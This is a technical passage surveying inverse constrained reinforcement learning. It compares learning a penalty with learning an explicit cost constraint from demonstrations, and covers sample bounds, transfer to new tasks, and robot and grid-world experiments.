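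ICRL has to find the cost function as well, which adds a third level:

$$\max_c\; \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \min_\pi\; \bigl[J(\pi_E, r - \lambda c) - J(\pi, r - \lambda c)\bigr].$$

The innermost step finds the best policy for the current penalty weight. The middle step adjusts that weight, and the outer step searches for the cost function that most favors the expert $\pi_E$ over that policy.

Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, noticed that $\lambda$ and $c$ appear only as a product. Suppose the family of cost functions is a convex cone, which for this argument means that multiplying any member by a non-negative number gives another member. The learner can then drop $\lambda$ and solve

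$$\max_c\; \min_\pi\; \bigl[J(\pi_E, r - c) - J(\pi, r - c)\bigr].$$

The two-level and three-level problems have the same maximum. The two-level problem is the three-level one with $\lambda$ fixed at 1, so its maximum can't be higher. It can't be lower either, because for any $\lambda$ and $c$, the search already includes the product $\lambda c$ as a cost function. The two-level problem is ordinary IRL, except that the learner already knows the task reward $r$ and only has to infer a correction to it.

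The condition rules out networks whose output always lies between 0 and 1, as in Anwar and colleagues' method, because doubling an output of 0.8 gives 1.6, which is outside that range. Hugessen and colleagues' preferred version lets the output grow past 1, discourages negative values, and pushes the cost of the expert's steps towards zero.

### The simpler method on simulated robots

Hugessen and colleagues tested the two-level method on five simulated control tasks: Ant, Half Cheetah, Walker, Swimmer and Inverted Pendulum. The hidden constraints mostly restrict the robot's horizontal position. The researchers trained each version five times for five million steps each. They measured the reward earned before the first violation and the share of runs with at least one violation, then compared the results with MECL, an implementation of Anwar and colleagues' three-level method.

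The basic version violated the constraint in significantly fewer runs than MECL on three of the four summary statistics. Its rewards were generally higher, but not always significantly. A fuller version, which adds separate value estimates for reward and cost and periodically resets part of the network, earned significantly more reward than MECL on all four statistics and had significantly fewer violations on three. In three of the five tasks, at least one two-level version clearly earned more reward than MECL, with a similar violation rate. In the other two, the uncertainty was too large to distinguish them from MECL.

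In another Half Cheetah test, 20%, 50% or 80% of the training demonstrations broke the constraint. Both methods kept violations near zero. The two-level method earned more reward in all three cases, but the difference was significant only at 20%.

Hugessen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is weakened because their method and MECL used different reinforcement learning algorithms to train the policy. When they tried the three-level method with their own algorithm, none of six settings worked consistently well across the tasks. Some of the advantage may therefore come from the algorithm or its tuning. They conclude that the simpler method is competitive, not that it is always better.

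A follow-up, *Lane-Following with Simple ICRL*, applied the method to small robot cars that should stay in the right-hand lane. The reward for speed was known, and the learner inferred the rest from demonstrations by a program that drove well. On a large loop, the resulting policy spent nearly twice as long in the correct lane as one trained on speed alone. Policies trained with a hand-written reward, or with IRL from scratch, kept to the lane better but hardly moved forward. The learned penalty balanced speed and lane-keeping more usefully, but it still traded one against the other, and the car sometimes left its lane.

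### Why a constraint may take more data to learn

Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compared the two approaches in theory. They call the two-level method inverse reward correction. If $S$ is the number of states, $A$ the number of actions, $R_{\max}$ the largest reward and $\alpha$ the accuracy wanted, the numbers of samples that suffice are, up to logarithmic factors,

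$$n_{\text{penalty}} \lesssim \frac{4\gamma^2 R_{\max}^2\,SA}{(1-\gamma)^4\alpha^2}, \qquad n_{\text{constraint}} \lesssim \frac{\gamma^2\sigma^2\,SA}{(1-\gamma)^6\alpha^2}.$$

The second bound, from *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Li and Liu, 2024), has an extra factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 10,000 at a discount factor of 0.99.

The factor of 10,000 arises because the constraint learner must also work out which of the actions the expert avoided would have earned more. To do this it compares long-run totals, in which a small error about the next state affects everything that follows. At a discount factor of 0.99, the future is worth about 100 steps, so the possible error grows by another factor of 100. The number of samples needed rises with the square of the error, so it grows by a factor of 10,000.

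The constants matter too. In the constraint bound,

$$\sigma = \sqrt{3}\,\gamma\,C_{\max}\left(\frac{R_{\max}(3+\gamma)}{A_{\min}} + 1 - \gamma\right),$$

where $C_{\max}$ is the largest cost and $A_{\min}$ is the smallest non-zero difference in long-run reward between an action and the expert's choice. Halving $A_{\min}$ roughly quadruples the bound. A rule that pays only slightly to break can therefore be very expensive to learn.

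Both formulas are upper bounds, so they don't prove that constraint learning needs 10,000 times as much data. Like Metelli and colleagues' bound, they assume the learner can query any state, which a driving log doesn't allow.

### What survives a change of task

Yue and colleagues prove that the additional effort can be worthwhile when the task changes. An action is critical if it would earn more reward than the expert's action, so that only a constraint explains why the expert avoids it. With a hard constraint, any cost function that ICRL infers accurately enough will keep the agent away from every action that is critical in both the old and new tasks. The shortcut is critical in both, because it gains 3 points in one task and 8 in the other.

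A learned penalty does not give this protection. Let $m$ be the difference in long-run value between the expert's action and the forbidden one in the old task, with the penalty included. If the new rewards and dynamics raise the forbidden action's long-run value by more than $m$ relative to every alternative, the agent will take it. For the shortcut, $m$ is 2 and the relative value rises by 5, so the agent takes it.

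They also work through a two-by-five grid in which the direct route to the goal crosses one forbidden cell. With a reward of 10 at the goal, a discount factor of 0.7 and a penalty of 3 for the forbidden cell, going around is worth 2.40 at the decisive step and going through is worth 1.90. In the new task, the goal is worth 20 and some moves sometimes go astray. With the same penalty, going around is now worth 4.05 and going through is worth 6.80, so the penalty no longer makes the safe route the better choice. Doubling the goal's reward would have this effect by itself, since going around would be worth only 4.80 even if no moves went astray.

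How well learned constraints prevent danger in a new task depends on how much that task overlaps with the earlier ones. If a driver's next destination lies across a frozen lake that nobody had a reason to cross before, the old cost function doesn't forbid crossing it. The 2024 paper on exploration shows the same gap in two of its four grid worlds, where the learner recovered only the constraints the expert would have gained by breaking and missed others that made no difference to the expert.

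A learned constraint can also be wrong under new dynamics, because it tends to include states from which failure was unavoidable under the old ones. Qadri and colleagues compare this to learning a value function, which estimates future reward under particular dynamics, when the aim was to learn the reward. They add that arguments that rewards transfer often assume features that don't depend on the dynamics, and a constraint learned from raw states doesn't have such features.

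### The experiments on transfer

Yue and colleagues tested both methods on four seven-by-seven grids. In the original environments, 5% of moves went in a random direction and reaching the goal earned 1 point. In the new ones, 10% of moves were random and the goal earned 2, 7, 7 or 15 points. The penalty method learned faster in the original environments, but its policies broke the constraints in the new ones. When policies were trained with the transferred cost functions, their costs fell to zero and they earned about as much as the expert.

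The researchers repeated the comparison on Half Cheetah, where an invisible boundary lies behind the robot. They multiplied the rewards by 1.1 and added noise to the robot's observations. The transferred penalty failed to prevent violations, and the cost function did better. Because the researchers made both changes at once, we can't tell whether the 10% rise in reward alone would have made the penalty fail. They also did only three training runs.

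A fixed penalty must fail if the reward for breaking the rule grows enough, and the grid results mostly confirm this arithmetic. In those experiments the reward grew by up to 15 times, but they don't show how often rewards change that much in real tasks.

There is also evidence that a learned penalty can be reused if the learner separates it from the task reward. Jang, Song and Park (2023), in *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, split the reward into a part for the task and a remainder that acts as a soft constraint. They trained the two parts to favour policies as different as possible, so that the remainder would contain little that was specific to the task. In new scenarios, their method's task-success rate was up to 72% higher than the next best method's. They also demonstrated the method on two real robot tasks.

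### Learn a penalty, then use it as a constraint

Hugessen and colleagues have a good answer to the transfer problem. Their learned correction is the same function that the three-level method would find, up to a multiplying factor. Someone can therefore take it to a new task, treat it as a cost function with a limit, and learn a new multiplier to weight it correctly. They conclude that there is "no loss in the transferability". In the shortcut example, the learned cost of 5 rules out the shortcut once the multiplier exceeds 1.6.

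Yue and colleagues transferred the penalty at its original weight, so their experiments don't test this proposal. Their results count against keeping the weight fixed, which is a separate choice from learning the cost function by ordinary IRL.

The proposal needs a correction that behaves like a cost. When the cost limit is zero, any positive cost, however small, forbids a behaviour, so a false positive forbids something harmless. A general reward correction can be positive or negative, and can contain bonuses that cancel out in one environment but not in another. Hugessen and colleagues discourage negative costs and push the expert's costs towards zero, which helps but can't establish that an unfamiliar side street is safe.

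The method also has to learn the new multiplier from violations. In the example, the agent took the forbidden shortcut twice before the multiplier was high enough to deter it. Such violations are harmless in a simulator but unacceptable on a road. If violations are rare, the multiplier also changes erratically. Suppose the limit is one crash in 100,000 trips and the policy crashes five times as often. A batch of 10,000 simulated trips still has a 61% chance of containing no crash, and the multiplier then falls even though the policy is too dangerous. The multiplier does rise on average over many batches, so the method needs a great deal of simulation.

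Ramirez and colleagues also favor a stated limit because raising it is a visible change that others can question. Lowering a penalty relaxes a safety requirement too, but it can pass for routine tuning. In one image-classification example they describe, tuning the penalty by trial and error took seven full training runs to reach a target that a constrained method can reach in one. They don't object to penalties for soft preferences, such as comfort.

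### Limits above zero

Every trip carries some risk, so driving needs a soft constraint, and the size of the cost matters again.

Yue and colleagues give an example, simplified here by leaving out discounting. Entering a certain cell has a true cost of 1, and the limit is 0.8, so the expert goes around. A learned cost of 0.85 is also consistent with this behaviour. In a new environment, the move towards the cell succeeds only 90% of the time. The true expected cost is then 0.9, which is still over the limit, but the learned one is 0.765, so the agent goes in. Safe behaviour again gave only a lower bound on severity, and learning safety as a separate constraint did not supply the missing information.

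A soft constraint is still more robust than a penalty to changes in the reward. When Yue and colleagues raised the goal's reward from 1 to 2 in steps of 0.2, the learned penalty became unsafe at 1.6, while the cost function stayed safe throughout.

### When the constraint is known and the reward is not

A designer who writes the safety rules by hand has the opposite problem and must learn the task reward from experts who obeyed those rules. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) shows that ignoring the rules during learning distorts the learned reward.

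Their smallest example has one state and two actions. Suppose a driver gets 2 points for taking the motorway and none for the side road, but a rule allows the motorway on at most 75% of trips. Under the maximum-entropy model, the driver would take the motorway on 88% of trips without the rule and 75% with it. A learner that doesn't know about the rule infers from the three-to-one odds that the motorway is worth 1.1 points more than the side road. An agent trained on that estimate would still take the motorway on only 75% of trips if the rule were lifted. A learner that knows the rule can infer only that the difference is at least 1.1 points.

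They prove that a reward learned this way is guaranteed to carry over to all nearby dynamics and every possible limit only if the learner has recovered it exactly, up to an added constant. One way to ensure this is to restrict the reward's features so that no combination of them can reproduce the safety costs or the bonuses that cancel out. A driving reward with its own collision feature would violate this restriction if the constraint also counts collisions.

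They checked the theory on a grid of 36 cells with two restricted areas. One set of 20 features, for the cells along the edge, meets the condition. A set with a feature for every cell doesn't. The table gives the shortfall from the best achievable score:

| What the learner assumed | Original limits | Limits removed |
|---|---|---|
| Known constraints, 20 features | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| Known constraints, 36 features | below 0.001 | 0.002 |
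| No constraints, 20 features | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| No constraints, 36 features | 0.01 | 0.59 |

With 36 features, ignoring the constraints appeared to do little harm until the limits changed. These learners knew the expert's behaviour exactly, so the errors come from the method, not from a shortage of demonstrations.

Changes in dynamics are easier to handle, because Villin and colleagues prove guarantees for demonstrations from several environments that hold under any new dynamics. These guarantees don't cover a new task in which breaking a rule earns more reward.

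### A test that could settle it

Hugessen and colleagues tested their learned costs in the environments where they had learned them, while Yue and colleagues changed the environment but kept the penalty's weight fixed. A decisive test would give both methods the same demonstrations, with no violations in them, and then move to new tasks where breaking the rule earns more. It would use the same networks and the same reinforcement learning algorithm throughout, and compare three agents:

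1. one with the two-level method's penalty at its original weight,
2. one that uses the same learned function as a constraint, with a new multiplier,
3. one with a cost function from the three-level method.

If the second agent is as safe as the third and earns as much reward, the simpler way of learning is good enough and only the frozen weight caused the problem. If the third is safer, that is a reason to use the harder method.

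*ILCL* (2025) is a useful model for the later stages. It transferred learned constraints to 18 new, randomly generated environments across three tasks, trained a fresh policy in each, and gave the IRL methods extra features to help them learn the reward. A test of rare dangers should also change one thing at a time, first the reward for breaking the rule and then the dynamics. The simulator should include some dangers that the agent earned no reward for approaching in the original task, like the frozen lake, because neither method is likely to have learned about them.

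The training data would not have to include failures, as Zhang and colleagues' method shows. But rare failures make evaluation harder, because telling apart two agents that break the rule about once in 100,000 runs can take millions of runs of each, for every new task.
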